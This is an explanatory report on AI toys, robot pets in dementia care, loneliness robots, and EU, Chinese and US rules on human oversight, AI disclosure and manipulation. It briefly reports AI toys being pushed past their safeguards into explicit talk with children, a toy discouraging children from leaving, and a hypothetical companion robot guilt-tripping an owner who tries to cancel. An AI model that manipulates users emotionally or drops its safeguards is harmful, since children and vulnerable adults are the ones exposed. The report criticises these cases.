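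It took persistent questioning to get the panda to talk explicitly, and few three-year-olds would manage it. But the panda could resume a conversation a month later, and switching it off and on didn't restore its safeguards. So an older brother could push it into explicit talk one evening, and his little sister could later continue the same conversation. Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed their listings for the toys that PIRG had flagged.

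ConsumerAffairs' *These popular Christmas toys could put your kids at risk* reports that Kumma and Miko 3 both did better than the year before. Miko 3 no longer discouraged users from leaving. This suggests that the worst behaviour comes from design and that public testing can change it. It is less clear that a manufacturer would fix a toy whose only fault was being too good at acting as a best friend, since children would enjoy it and parents might not complain.

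In the first study to observe children playing with a commercial AI toy, University of Cambridge researchers found milder problems with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. Gabbo said nothing explicit, but it was bad at taking turns in conversation, and the misunderstandings interrupted the children's play. One girl told it that she loved it, and a boy called it his friend. The researchers want such toys to make clear that they are computers without feelings.

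### What parents can see and control

Parents usually oversee these toys after a conversation has happened, if at all. Grem and Bondu give parents written transcripts, but Miko 3 did not when Common Sense Media tested it. Parents can use a transcript to find out what the toy told their child, but it also means that the company has a record of what the child said, and that parents may read something the child thought was secret. In Common Sense Media's poll, 42% of parents wanted AI toys to save no data at all, which would rule out transcripts too.

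How a toy listens affects how easily children can tell when it is recording. Murray and colleagues tested four toys in 2025. One recorded only while the child held down a button. Another started recording at a wake word and continued for 10 seconds after the speaker stopped. A third listened all the time, and surprised the researchers by joining a nearby conversation. The button is the easiest for a child to understand, and a visiting friend can see when someone is pressing it.

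Physical controls are also easier to check than settings in an app. Miko 3 has a shutter that covers its camera. In its 2026 tests, PIRG found that the camera in another toy, the Ropet Kamomo, took pictures unexpectedly even with the toy's "Minor Mode" switched on.

Miko's most useful change may be a setting that turns off the chatbot but keeps the robot's ready-made games and stories. Parents can then remove the unpredictable part without taking away a toy their child loves. Common Sense Media found that some other companies sell toys as always-available companions but limit free use to 30 hours a month. When the hours run out, parents have to pay or explain to a young child who is attached to the toy why it has stopped talking.

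## What happens when patients and older people form relationships with robots?

Researchers have run randomised trials of robot pets in care homes, mostly with people who have dementia, so there is more evidence here than for children's talking toys, which have almost no controlled studies. Residents pay attention to the robots and many enjoy them, but it is unclear how much of the comfort comes from the robotics. Researchers also know very little about what happens when a robot is no longer available.

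### The seal with its robotics off

The strongest trial of Paro, the robot seal, involved 415 residents with dementia in 28 Australian care homes. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool*, Moyle, Jones and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned whole homes to three groups. In nine homes, each resident had Paro to themselves for 15 minutes, three afternoons a week, for ten weeks. In ten others, residents had the same sessions with a Paro whose robotic features were switched off. The remaining nine homes continued their usual care.

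An assistant handed over Paro, a robotic seal, with a scripted introduction and then left. In earlier studies, a helper had stayed to encourage people to engage with the robot, which made it hard to tell whether the benefits came from the robot or the helper.

The researchers filmed the residents and timed how long they looked at the seal, talked to it or showed various emotions. The table gives the significant differences after ten weeks, as Cohen's d.

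| Outcome | Paro against switched-off seal | Paro against usual care | Switched-off seal against usual care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looking at the seal | 0.61 more | no seal to look at | no seal to look at |
| Talking to the seal | 0.29 more | no seal to talk to | no seal to talk to |
| Pleasure | not significant | 0.20 more | not significant |
| Blank expression | not significant | 0.18 less | 0.20 less |
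| Agitation on video | not significant | 0.12 less | not significant |
| Agitation rated by staff | not significant | not significant | not significant |

Residents looked at the robotic seal and talked to it more because it was switched on. The working seal did not improve mood or agitation significantly more than the switched-off one, so much of the comfort may come from holding something soft that weighs about as much as a newborn baby. However, only the working seal did better than usual care on pleasure and agitation, so its movements and sounds may add a little comfort that the trial was too small to detect. Moyle and colleagues conclude that a soft toy can be effective when money is short.

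Paro's effect on pleasure, compared with usual care, fell from 0.78 in the first week to 0.35 in the tenth. Five weeks after the sessions ended, it had almost disappeared.

Residents with the working seal also showed more anger in the first and fifth weeks than those receiving usual care. A few people accounted for most of it. They were angry because the seal had interrupted what they were doing, other residents kept handling it, or somebody had taken it away, but they weren't angry with the seal itself.

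The measurements have weaknesses. Many staff left the agitation questionnaire incomplete. Each video coder worked on only one group, so differences between coders could be mistaken for an effect of the robot seal, although the coders agreed closely with one another.

### Later trials and a 2026 review

Paro costs about £5,000, so researchers have also tested cheaper robot pets. Bradwell, Edwards and colleagues gave a robot cat and a robot dog to each of four care homes in Cornwall, England, and compared these homes with four that had none (*Implementing Affordable Socially Assistive Pet Robots in Care Homes*, 2022). After four months, symptoms such as anxiety, depression and delusions had fallen in the homes with robot pets and risen in the others.

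This result is less certain than it looks. The staff who rated the symptoms knew which homes had pets, and the second round of ratings came in May 2020, early in the pandemic. By then, 20 of the 83 residents had died, 15 of them in the homes with pets. The researchers examined the deaths because they were concerned about infection control. Infections can spread through a whole home, so with only four homes in each group, the imbalance is weak evidence that the pets contributed to the deaths. But losing over a third of one group makes the comparison between the groups less reliable.

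Inoue, Kono and colleagues (2026), in *A Randomized Trial Using PARO with Minimal Caregiver Involvement*, put Paro in the common rooms of six Japanese group homes for one-hour sessions, either once or three times a week, for a month. Carers' reported burden fell significantly more with three sessions a week than with one, but the difference in residents' symptoms was not significant. The trial had no comparison group without Paro, the pandemic ended it early, and one of the researchers works at the institute that developed the robot.

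The most recent overview, Kim and Jeon's *Care Robots as Emerging Health Technologies* (2026), is less encouraging. It reviewed 34 randomised trials with people of all ages. Of seven outcomes, only neuropsychiatric symptoms improved significantly, by 0.44 standard deviations on average. That result rests on six trials, and omitting any one of five of them made it non-significant. Kim and Jeon estimate that the effect in a new setting could range from a modest worsening (−0.42) to a very large improvement (1.30). They conclude that the evidence doesn't yet support routine use.

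Their review also has problems. It pools results from children having needle procedures and distressed older people into one estimate for stress and pain. It also uses the staff questionnaires from Moyle's trial instead of the videos, and attributes one of that trial's results to a different study. An earlier pooled analysis, summarised in *From Social Robotics to Ecological Cognitive Care*, found significant improvements in agitation and mood, but not in depression or quality of life. Robot pets probably help some residents a little, but nobody can predict how much they will help in a particular care home.

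It is also unclear who benefits most. *Effectiveness of digital technologies to engage and support the wellbeing of people* describes a study in which residents with milder dementia and less agitation gained more from Paro. However, *Quantitative Research on Digitalized Treatment Options for Older Adults With Mental Illness* reports that Paro seemed more useful in advanced dementia. Staff therefore have to try a robot with each resident and see how they respond.

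### Measuring deception and attachment

These trials measured mood and behaviour, but not whether residents believed in the robot or would miss it. *Designing Ethical Social Robots* (van Maris, Zook and colleagues, 2020) studied both questions with 14 people aged 61 to 90 in two retirement villages. Each had eight short sessions over four weeks with Pepper, a humanoid robot that talked about the wonders of the world. An experimenter triggered the robot's turns in the conversation.

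Ten of fourteen people had four sessions with an expressive Pepper robot and four with an unexpressive one, in varying order. The other four people met only the unexpressive version. The expressive version raised its chin and spoke faster and at a higher pitch when the content was happy, and lowered its chin and spoke more slowly and at a lower pitch when the content was sad.

The researchers measured deception indirectly, reasoning that if people rated the expressive Pepper as more intelligent, or more of a social being, its display might have deceived them. Ratings of the two versions did not differ significantly. The ten people who had met both versions saw Pepper as more of a social being than the other four did (p = 0.046). But this was one of 13 scales, and 13 independent tests would have about an even chance of producing at least one such result by luck. The ratings are also a poor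 measure of deception because someone can enjoy Pepper's company without believing that it feels anything.

At the end, the researchers explained what they meant by emotional deception and asked participants about it directly. Three of the 14 called the robot deceptive, but all three found this acceptable because it would otherwise have seemed too much like a machine.

The researchers measured attachment with nine statements adapted from a questionnaire about attachment to products. Most people scored low or medium, and scores didn't rise over the four weeks. Two people scored high halfway through, and their scores stayed high. Both were among the three who called Pepper deceptive, so people can evidently recognise a robot's emotions as a display and still be attached to it.

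Four people said they would miss Pepper, but two of them had scored low on attachment. They may have meant they would miss the visits. Thirteen participants had partners and said they weren't lonely, and the researchers excluded two people with low cognitive scores. The study is therefore a poor guide to how attached an isolated person with dementia might become.

### Loneliness and the people behind the robot

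Murayama and Takase (2025), in *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Digital Social Robots in Reducing Loneliness*, ran a randomised trial with lonely people living alone in or near Tokyo. The 68 who completed it were 82 years old on average, and nearly all were women. Half had a small talking robot called BOCCO emo at home for four weeks, and the others had no robot until the study ended. On a loneliness scale from 20 to 80, scores fell by 3.7 points with the robot and 0.6 without it. The difference was 3.1 points, with a plausible range of 0.4 to 5.9.

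When a participant spoke to the robot, her message went to a human operator on shift, who wrote a reply for the robot to say aloud. Family members could also send messages through it. Murayama and Takase expect their findings to apply to a wide range of social robots, but participants said that replies from people made the conversations feel authentic. To isolate the robot's contribution, the researchers would have had to let the control group talk to the same operators by telephone.

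Evidence about other robots is mixed. *A scoping review of generative AI and digital twins in tackling loneliness* describes a two-month study of 60 older people living alone, in which those with an AI care robot improved more than a control group on loneliness, isolation and depression. Loneliness fell in some groups of people who used Hyodol, a South Korean robot doll, but not significantly.

Pooled trials leave it unclear whether the technology helps. *Effectiveness of AI-based conversational and socially assistive agents in older adults* combined three trials with 190 people. The average effect favoured the technology, but the plausible range ran from a huge benefit to a large harm. *AI Applications to Reduce Loneliness Among Older Adults* found significant reductions in loneliness in six of nine studies, though some of the nine were not randomised.

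Companies' own figures are weaker evidence if they come from customer surveys with no control group. In the Tokyo trial, such a survey would have shown a fall of 3.7 points and 76% of users satisfied, but some of that fall also occurred among people without a robot. Leaving out people who had returned their robots would have made the results look even better. Customers can also be satisfied with a product that hasn't made them less lonely.

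### Company, or a substitute for it

*Ethical concerns with the use of intelligent assistive technology* (Wangmo, Lipps and colleagues, 2019) is based on interviews with 20 clinicians and researchers in Switzerland, Germany and Italy about technology for people with dementia. The interviews did not include patients or families, who might have had different priorities.

Several interviewees feared that technology would replace human contact. One said that many interactions in hospitals and nursing homes are already too brief, and that if technology replaces them, "patients will be deprived even more of what they need most". A manager who sees a resident sitting calmly with a robot seal has less reason to send somebody in.

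But for many residents, the alternative is an empty afternoon. Another interviewee saw technology as a last option but still preferred it to no care. A robot can also bring people together. *Evaluating a co-developed pet robot intervention and implementation for residents with dementia* (Koh, Carroll and colleagues, 2026) reports that robot cats and dogs helped staff get into the rooms of residents who normally kept them out. One woman had lived in the home for years but kept to her room. Her daughter said, "She never thought about this place as a home, till the dog came along." After sessions with the robot dog, the woman had been coming out to the common areas for months.

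A staff member took part in every session in that study. A pet used this way gives staff a reason to sit down with a resident, but it doesn't save them time.

Researchers can measure how a robot affects human visits. In the Tokyo trial, participants' contact with other people didn't change, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out a loss of nearly two contacts a week. The trial also lasted only four weeks, which is too short for a family to get out of the habit of visiting. A care home could count visits before and after it introduces a robot.

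### Dignity

One doctor told Wangmo and colleagues that using robots felt like deceiving people, and that "for me it is all about dignity". The doctor had no objection to a stuffed toy, but thought that staff present Paro, a robot seal, as something other than a toy. Critics also worry that giving adults robot pets means treating them like infants.

An interviewee who worked with two residents who needed their dolls all day took the opposite view and saw no reason to object if a doll was good for the resident. Taking away a doll because it looks childish would spare visitors embarrassment but leave the resident worse off.

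Much depends on whether anyone asked the person what they like. *From digital companionship to capability building* notes that many older people use technology to learn, create or take part in public life, and don't want companionship from it. Giving everyone on a corridor a robotic seal because they are old would be undignified, even if several of them enjoyed it.

### Consent when memory fails

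In Bradwell and colleagues' trial, 30 residents could consent for themselves, and authorised third parties decided for the other 53. A relative usually knows the resident best, but may want the robot partly to ease their own guilt about not visiting. One of Wangmo and colleagues' interviewees said the relative's decision should match what the patient would have wanted.

Most interviewees favoured asking people in advance, while they can still decide. But somebody who agreed to a robot at 75 may find it frightening at 85. One interviewee said that if a patient dislikes the robot, "it is also a decision that must be respected", even if the patient can't explain why. Moyle and colleagues similarly asked for residents' spoken assent at every session, regardless of who had signed the consent form.

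The reverse case is harder. Suppose a retired professor wrote that she never wanted a toy animal, but now beams whenever she holds her neighbour's robot cat. Following her instruction respects the views she held when she could weigh them up, and she may have cared a great deal about not being fooled. But she would now lose the cat without understanding why. It seems better to let her hold it, and to tell her family why, unless her objection came from a deep conviction, such as a religious one.

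Consent may also go out of date because the robot changes. Wangmo and colleagues note that an AI system can acquire new functions after somebody has agreed to it. If a software update enables a purring robot cat to talk and record, staff should ask for consent again.

### A companion that listens

A talking companion can remind its owner to take her medicine and could alert someone if she sounded ill. One interviewee was happy for a doctor to receive such warnings and thought people should decide for themselves who else could use their data. Another worried that insurers might use the data against patients.

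Companionship makes this problem worse because people confide in a companion. A widow who told BOCCO emo about her husband's death was also telling whichever operator was on shift. She may have welcomed that, and the system worked because of the operators' replies. But a person with dementia could forget that an operator was listening.

A third interviewee said that patients must be able to switch off tracking for a while if they don't want to be observed. That won't protect a patient who has forgotten that the device is tracking her, so a robot that doesn't record is safer for her. The robotic cats and dogs in Koh and colleagues' study respond through touch and movement sensors, so a robot can be good company without transmitting conversations.

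### When the robot goes away

Anyone who introduces a robot that will later disappear is knowingly creating a loss. A resident who forgets why the robot is gone may look for it every day. People also lose pets and friends, and hardly anyone advises lonely people to avoid both, but somebody usually decides to withdraw a robot or could have prevented its loss.

There is little evidence about how people react when a robot is taken away. Some residents in Moyle and colleagues' trial got angry when assistants took away Paro, a robotic seal, but five weeks after the last session the group's mood was not significantly worse than under usual care. This is mildly reassuring, though residents had only borrowed Paro for 15 minutes at a time, and somebody who has slept beside a robot for two years might react very differently.

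Researchers have dealt with this in practical ways. Van Maris and colleagues gave each participant a photograph of themselves with Pepper and a contact in case they wanted to see the robot again. Bradwell and colleagues let the homes keep the robot cats and dogs. Simple robot pets can also keep working after their maker's servers close, whereas children's Moxie robots stopped.

### A robot cat for Edith

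Suppose Edith is 88, has moderate dementia and rarely leaves her room. When a care worker shows her a robot cat, she strokes it and asks what it had for breakfast. The staff have to decide whether to bring the cat back tomorrow, whatever they think about the arguments over deception.

Before they do, they should establish:

- what they hope the cat will help with, and whether pain, poor hearing or boredom explains the problem better
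- whether she likes cats, what she has said about such things in the past, and who can legally decide for her
- whether she can use it comfortably (in Koh and colleagues' study, the pets were too heavy for some residents, and stroking one hurt a woman's shoulder)
- whether an ordinary soft toy would do as well, which they can find out by offering one first
- how they will clean the cat, whether it records anything, and who will replace it if it breaks
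- how often people visit her now, and how long staff spend with her
- what everyone will say if she asks whether it is alive.

If she asks, they can gently tell her that it is a robot, but they don't have to correct her every time she talks to it.

Staff should offer her the cat at each session and accept a refusal. They should note whether she talks, smiles or relaxes, and whether she worries about the cat. Trying to feed it may be harmless, since looking after something can give people a sense of purpose, but saving her own lunch for it is a bad sign. Staff should also watch for quarrels if other residents want to hold the cat.

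If she is delighted with the robot in the first week, that is only weak evidence of a lasting benefit, because much of Paro's effect on pleasure faded. Staff should review their notes after about six weeks and again after three months, comparing them with how she was before the robot arrived and how she was with the soft toy. They should also check whether her family still visits as often.

They should stop if:

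- she repeatedly pushes the cat away or seems frightened of it
- worry about the cat costs her sleep, meals or human company
- relatives or staff spend less time with her because she has the cat, and nobody can put this right
- anyone uses the cat to make her do as she is told
- the cat helps her no more than the soft toy did, and she wouldn't miss it.

If Edith is frightened, they should take the cat away at once. Otherwise they can shorten the sessions over a few weeks and have somebody visit her at the same time of day. They also need a charged spare or fresh batteries within reach in case the cat stops moving, because Edith may think it has died.

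## What does the law require of robots that teach, care and keep company?

In the European Union, the rules for a robot depend mainly on what it is for, so two identical machines can be subject to very different legal requirements. Edith's care home can decide for itself when to put the robot cat away, but it would have less freedom with a robot that lifted her out of bed or judged her mood from her face. Several of these requirements have not yet taken effect.

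| Date | What starts to apply in the EU |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on harmful manipulation and on inferring emotions at school or work |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI |
| 20 January 2027 | The new Machinery Regulation |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for listed uses of AI, such as assessing pupils |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in other regulated products, such as medical devices, and (by this date) equivalent rules for machinery |

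### The five abilities in Article 14

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers to design AI systems for human oversight, but it applies only to high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the Act lists its use, such as assessing students. It can also be high-risk because it is a product that EU safety law already regulates, or a safety component of one, and the product is of a kind that needs an outside assessment. A robot that only tells stories probably meets neither test, so Article 14 wouldn't apply to it.

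According to the official text, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the maker must supply a high-risk system in a way that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- stay aware of the tendency to rely on its output too much (automation bias)
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
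- intervene, or stop it in a way that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The last ability matters most for robots that move, because cutting the power to a lifting robot wouldn't keep the person in its arms safe.

The second requirement is the hardest to meet because it concerns the overseer's own habits. A maker might try to meet it with a warning in the manual, but that may not change much, since the volunteers who heard that a guide robot had broken down still followed it through smoke.

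All five apply "as appropriate and proportionate", so a regulator has to judge each case. Article 26 also requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article limits how many robots one nurse may oversee at once.

### Why most robots' safety software left the Act's direct rules

Many robots are also legally machinery, meaning roughly an assembly of linked parts, at least one of which moves under power. Their makers therefore faced two overlapping sets of rules for the same safety software. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, removed most of the overlap. For AI that is high-risk because it forms part of a machine, only a few of the AI Act's articles now apply, and Article 14 is not among them.

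The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that lawmakers empower it to adopt. These must apply by 2 August 2028 and reflect Article 14 and the Act's other technical requirements. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French body that follows workplace safety in Europe, says the aim is to reorganise the duties rather than eliminate them, and that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

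The list of articles that the delegated acts must reflect leaves out Article 26. A manufacturer will have to make a lifting robot that people can oversee, but this part of the law won't require the care home to assign somebody competent to oversee it. Employment and care law may require this, but they differ between countries.

After the change, a robot that assesses pupils still falls directly under the AI Act, even if it is machinery, because assessment is a listed use. Medical devices also remain directly under the Act, although the Commission may exempt them from particular requirements where medical-device law gives equal protection.

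The same amendment narrowed the meaning of "safety component" to exclude software that only makes a robot more convenient or efficient. Software still counts if its failure would endanger someone, whatever its purpose. The program that finds a person's mouth for a feeding arm exists to deliver food, but it would probably qualify because an error could put a fork in the person's eye.

A maker that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements, until it significantly changes the design. A robot that marks pupils' work and first went on sale in November 2027 could therefore be sold for years without complying with Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, which should protect pupils in state schools better than those in private ones.

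### What the Machinery Regulation asks for

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a directive from 2006. Some home robots may fall outside it, because it excludes household appliances for domestic use that come under EU rules on electrical or radio equipment. A robot vacuum cleaner is plainly an appliance, but it is debatable whether a humanoid that folds laundry is one. If it is, the protections described in the next few paragraphs do not apply to its owner.

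Where the Regulation does apply, it introduces a human supervisor for "autonomous mobile machinery", meaning machines that move around and operate safely without an operator's constant involvement. The supervisor watches from a distance, and not necessarily all the time. The machine must give the supervisor a complete and accurate view of what it is doing and alert them to danger that needs their intervention. The supervisor can only stop the machine, start it or send it to a safe position.

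The new machinery regulation requires a supervisory function for autonomous robots only "where relevant", a phrase it doesn't define. Its safety requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, so the manufacturer's risk assessment will presumably decide whether a robot needs one. CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, likewise describes the supervisor as a "possibility" in *The new machinery regulation is published*. A robot that does need the function must not be able to operate while the function is inactive, so a care home couldn't switch off the supervisor's tablet at night and leave such a robot running.

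One sentence in the text looks like a drafting mistake. It lets the supervisor act only when she can see the machine's movement and working area, directly or indirectly. Read literally, this would prevent a nurse from stopping the robot remotely if her camera feed failed, when she would most want to stop it. The drafters probably meant to restrict starting and moving the robot. A separate rule requires the emergency stop to work at all times.

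A remote expert driving a robot like NEO does much more than start and stop it, so he isn't a supervisor in this sense, and different rules apply. A remote-controlled mobile machine must stop automatically if its driver loses control or if a confirming signal fails to arrive within a set time. The feeding robot that halted after half a second without an all-clear worked on the same principle. More generally, a lost connection must not create a hazard, and an emergency stop must not add new risks.

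The Regulation also requires manufacturers to reduce operators' fatigue and stress to the minimum possible. One principle they must consider is avoiding monitoring that requires long concentration. Where relevant, a robot designed for varying levels of autonomy must tell its operators what it is going to do and why. This is close to a legal duty of legibility, though it applies only to operators and not to everyone within the robot's reach.

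### Robots that change after sale

Extra rules apply to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour". Such a machine must not act beyond its defined task and space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. It must also record data about its safety-related decisions, and these data must be kept for a year. If machine learning of this kind carries out a safety function, such as detecting a person in the robot's path, the manufacturer must have a third party assess it.

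The Regulation does not technically define self-evolving behaviour, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out. A robot that keeps learning in a customer's home clearly has it. It is less clear whether a robot does if the manufacturer trained its vision software once and then froze it. Manufacturers of frozen systems have a commercial reason to say that their robots don't, since a third-party assessment takes time and money. A cautious regulator could argue that frozen systems also count, because nobody fully specified their behaviour in advance either.

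The classroom robot that learned from its teacher's vetoes shows how limited these rules are. Its behaviour evolved as it learned when to congratulate a child, but encouragement isn't a safety function. If a robot learned to discourage children at the wrong moments, that alone would not make a third-party assessment necessary.

The safety records are also less useful to an injured person than an ethical black box would be. The rule requires manufacturers to enable these records only to show a national authority, on its reasoned request, that the machine complies. It gives the injured person no right to see them.

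### The duty to say that it is AI

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required makers of AI systems that interact directly with people to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) list humanoid robots, AI companions and robotic pets among the systems covered. The guidelines aren't binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities are likely to follow them.

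A maker can skip the disclosure if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person that they are interacting with AI. The European Commission reads this exception narrowly. Under its guidelines, visible mechanical parts make the AI more obvious, a close resemblance to a living animal makes it less obvious, and a realistic AI pet doesn't qualify. Most companion robots don't qualify either, because the exception doesn't cover systems likely to be used by children, older people or people with cognitive disabilities who would find the system's nature less obvious.

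One clear notice of what the system is, given before the first interaction, is usually enough, but the Commission expects periodic reminders where users are vulnerable or may become emotionally attached. A line in the terms and conditions isn't sufficient notice, and neither is a sound without words. The system should also disclose what it is whenever someone asks or seems confused about it.

This last point is hard to reconcile with dementia care. On the Commission's reading, the maker of an AI-powered robot seal should design it to correct a woman with dementia who talks to it as if it were alive, however often she forgets. The duty covers the maker's design, so a nurse can still use her judgment about what to say. It may not apply to a simple robot cat that purrs when stroked, because the cat's fixed responses may not count as AI.

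The disclosure duty also covers only the use of AI. Human operators wrote the robot's replies in the Tokyo loneliness trial. If AI had written them, a European maker would have to tell users. The duty doesn't require anyone to tell users that they are talking to a stranger working a shift, though data-protection law may.

### Manipulation and emotion inference

Article 5 of the AI Act bans two kinds of harmful influence. The first is using subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's ability to make an informed decision and so lead them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made. The second is exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or social or economic situation in a way that materially distorts behaviour. Both bans apply only if the practice causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains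 in *Prohibited practices* that authorities must assess each case individually.

There would be a strong case for applying the second ban to a robot that talked a woman with dementia into spending her savings on upgrades. The ban is much harder to apply to the widower whose robot whimpered when he tried to cancel, because nobody deceived him and another year's rent might not count as significant harm. Consumer law on unfair commercial practices might help him instead. A robot that acts hurt just enough to keep its owner at home an extra forty minutes a day falls even further short of the threshold, although over several years the lost time could matter more to her than the extra rent did to the widower.

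Article 5 also bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. *Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices in Education*, from the EU's adult-learning platform EPALE, notes an exception for medical and security uses, though the Act says "safety" rather than "security". The ban applies to inferences from biometric data, such as a face or tone of voice. A tutoring robot may therefore respond when a child says "I'm sad", but it may not infer sadness from her expression.

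A therapy robot that reads children's facial expressions, as the DREAM project's did, remains legal in a clinic. In a school, it would need the medical exception, which would not cover a teacher using the same robot for an ordinary spelling lesson. Care homes should be careful too, because a robot that reads residents' moods may also read the carers' faces, and the law restricts emotion recognition in workplaces.

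### One robot, three jobs

Suppose a firm sells a talking robot with a camera, an expressive face and a language model. A school uses it to assess reading, a clinic uses a version the firm markets for speech therapy after a stroke, and a man living alone uses it for company.

| | Classroom assessor | Medical device | Home companion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must people know that it is AI? | Yes | Yes | Yes, probably with reminders |
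| May it infer emotions from faces or voices? | Only for medical or safety reasons | Yes, for treatment, if the clinic tells patients | Yes, but this makes it high-risk |
| Does Article 14 apply? | From 2 December 2027 | From 2 August 2028, if the device needs an outside assessment | Only if it infers emotions, from 2 December 2027 |
| Does any EU rule limit attachment? | No specific rule | No specific rule | No specific rule |

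A teacher must be able to understand and overrule any grade a robot gives. The listed high-risk use also covers assessments that steer a pupil's learning, so a robot that picks each story to suit a child's progress may be high-risk even if it never gives a grade. A maker can argue that such a system poses no significant risk, but must document its reasons before selling the robot.

The legal requirements for a robot used in a clinic depend largely on what the company says the robot is for. If the company claims that the robot treats a speech disorder, medical-device law requires evidence for that claim. If the company sells the same robot as a pleasant way to practise talking, the law may treat it as an ordinary consumer product. This could reasonably confuse patients, since the exercises might be identical.

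The man at home has the least protection, even though he may spend more time with the robot than anyone at the school or clinic. If the robot infers his mood from his voice, the Act classifies it as high-risk, and its maker must design it for human oversight. But a person who uses AI privately isn't a deployer under the Act, so nobody has to appoint a competent overseer. He also has no duty to tell his visitors that the robot is reading their faces.

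Once the robot has said that it is AI, the Act does little to regulate a widower's attachment to it. The maker may program it to remember his late wife's birthday, greet him with "I missed you" and look sad when he goes out, provided this doesn't amount to harmful manipulation. The Act also doesn't require the company to plan for shutting down its servers, so a family in the position of Moxie's owners would have been told clearly that the robot was AI but could still have lost it.

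Lawmakers have some reason to leave the law as it is, since they can't easily define too much attachment, and a rule against emotional displays would take away something many owners enjoy. But a rule could limit how companies exploit attachment without measuring it. It could ban emotional appeals on the cancellation page, for example, or require three months' notice before a service closes.

### China and the American states

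In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on human-like interactive AI, covering services that imitate human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft would bar providers from designing a service to replace social contact or make users dependent. Providers would have to let users leave without obstruction, remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use, and give notice before withdrawing the service. They would need a guardian's consent to offer children emotional companionship, and they could not imitate an older user's relatives. The details may have changed since, so a company selling a companion robot in China should check the current text.

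These proposals address several cases that the European rules leave open, including the widower and the Moxie families. But to notice that a user is becoming dependent, a company has to monitor his conversations and emotional state, so protecting a lonely man better would mean watching him more closely. A ban on imitating relatives might spare some people a cruel deception, but it would also apply to a woman who wanted to hear her late husband's voice and knew it was artificial.

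In the United States, New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025 and California's in January 2026. Both apply to systems that sustain a human-like relationship with the user, probably including robots that remember earlier conversations. California exempts voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship nor tend to provoke emotional responses.

California and New York both require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. In New York, companies must also tell users at the start of an interaction that the companion isn't human (once a day is enough), and repeat the notice at least every three hours if the interaction continues. California requires a notice if a reasonable person might otherwise be misled. If a company knows a user is a child, California requires it to tell her she is talking to AI and remind her every three hours to take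 a break. People injured by a violation can sue in California, while New York leaves enforcement to its attorney general.

The three-hour interval suits a long chatbot session better than short daily use of a robot at home. A child who talked to her robot for 40 minutes every evening would spend over 240 hours a year with it and might never hear the reminder to take a break. Neither law limits how affectionately the robot may behave.

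### ISO 13482 and BS 8611

Technical standards fill in some of the detail that laws leave out. ISO 13482, an international standard from 2014, sets safety requirements for personal care robots that fetch and carry things, physically assist people (by supporting their weight, for example) or transport them. Manufacturers can use it to work through hazards such as collisions, falls and wrong decisions by the robot. It doesn't cover medical devices or toys, so it would apply to neither the clinic's robot nor a talking toy panda. ISO has been working on a new edition that covers service robots more broadly, so a care home that receives a certificate should check which edition it names.

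BS 8611, a British guide published in 2016 and revised in 2023, covers ethical hazards such as deception, overtrust, loss of privacy and dependence on the robot. It advises designers to treat these hazards much as engineers treat physical ones, by identifying them, judging how serious they are and reducing them. A designer who followed it would have to consider what happens when a child's robot stops working, which the AI Act does not require. But BS 8611 is only guidance, so a company could ignore it without breaking the law.

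Standards of both kinds are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. But if the EU formally recognises a standard under one of its product laws, regulators presume that a product meeting the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Manufacturers may still prove compliance in another way, but most will use the standard because it is easier. EUROGIP reported in August 2026 that no such standard on AI existed yet under the Machinery Regulation. Until one does, manufacturers can use recognised standards written for the AI Act.

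A school or care home can already write ISO 13482, BS 8611 or the transparency levels of IEEE 7001 into its purchase contract, and the supplier must then comply or lose the sale. A person buying a companion robot for their own home doesn't have this bargaining power.
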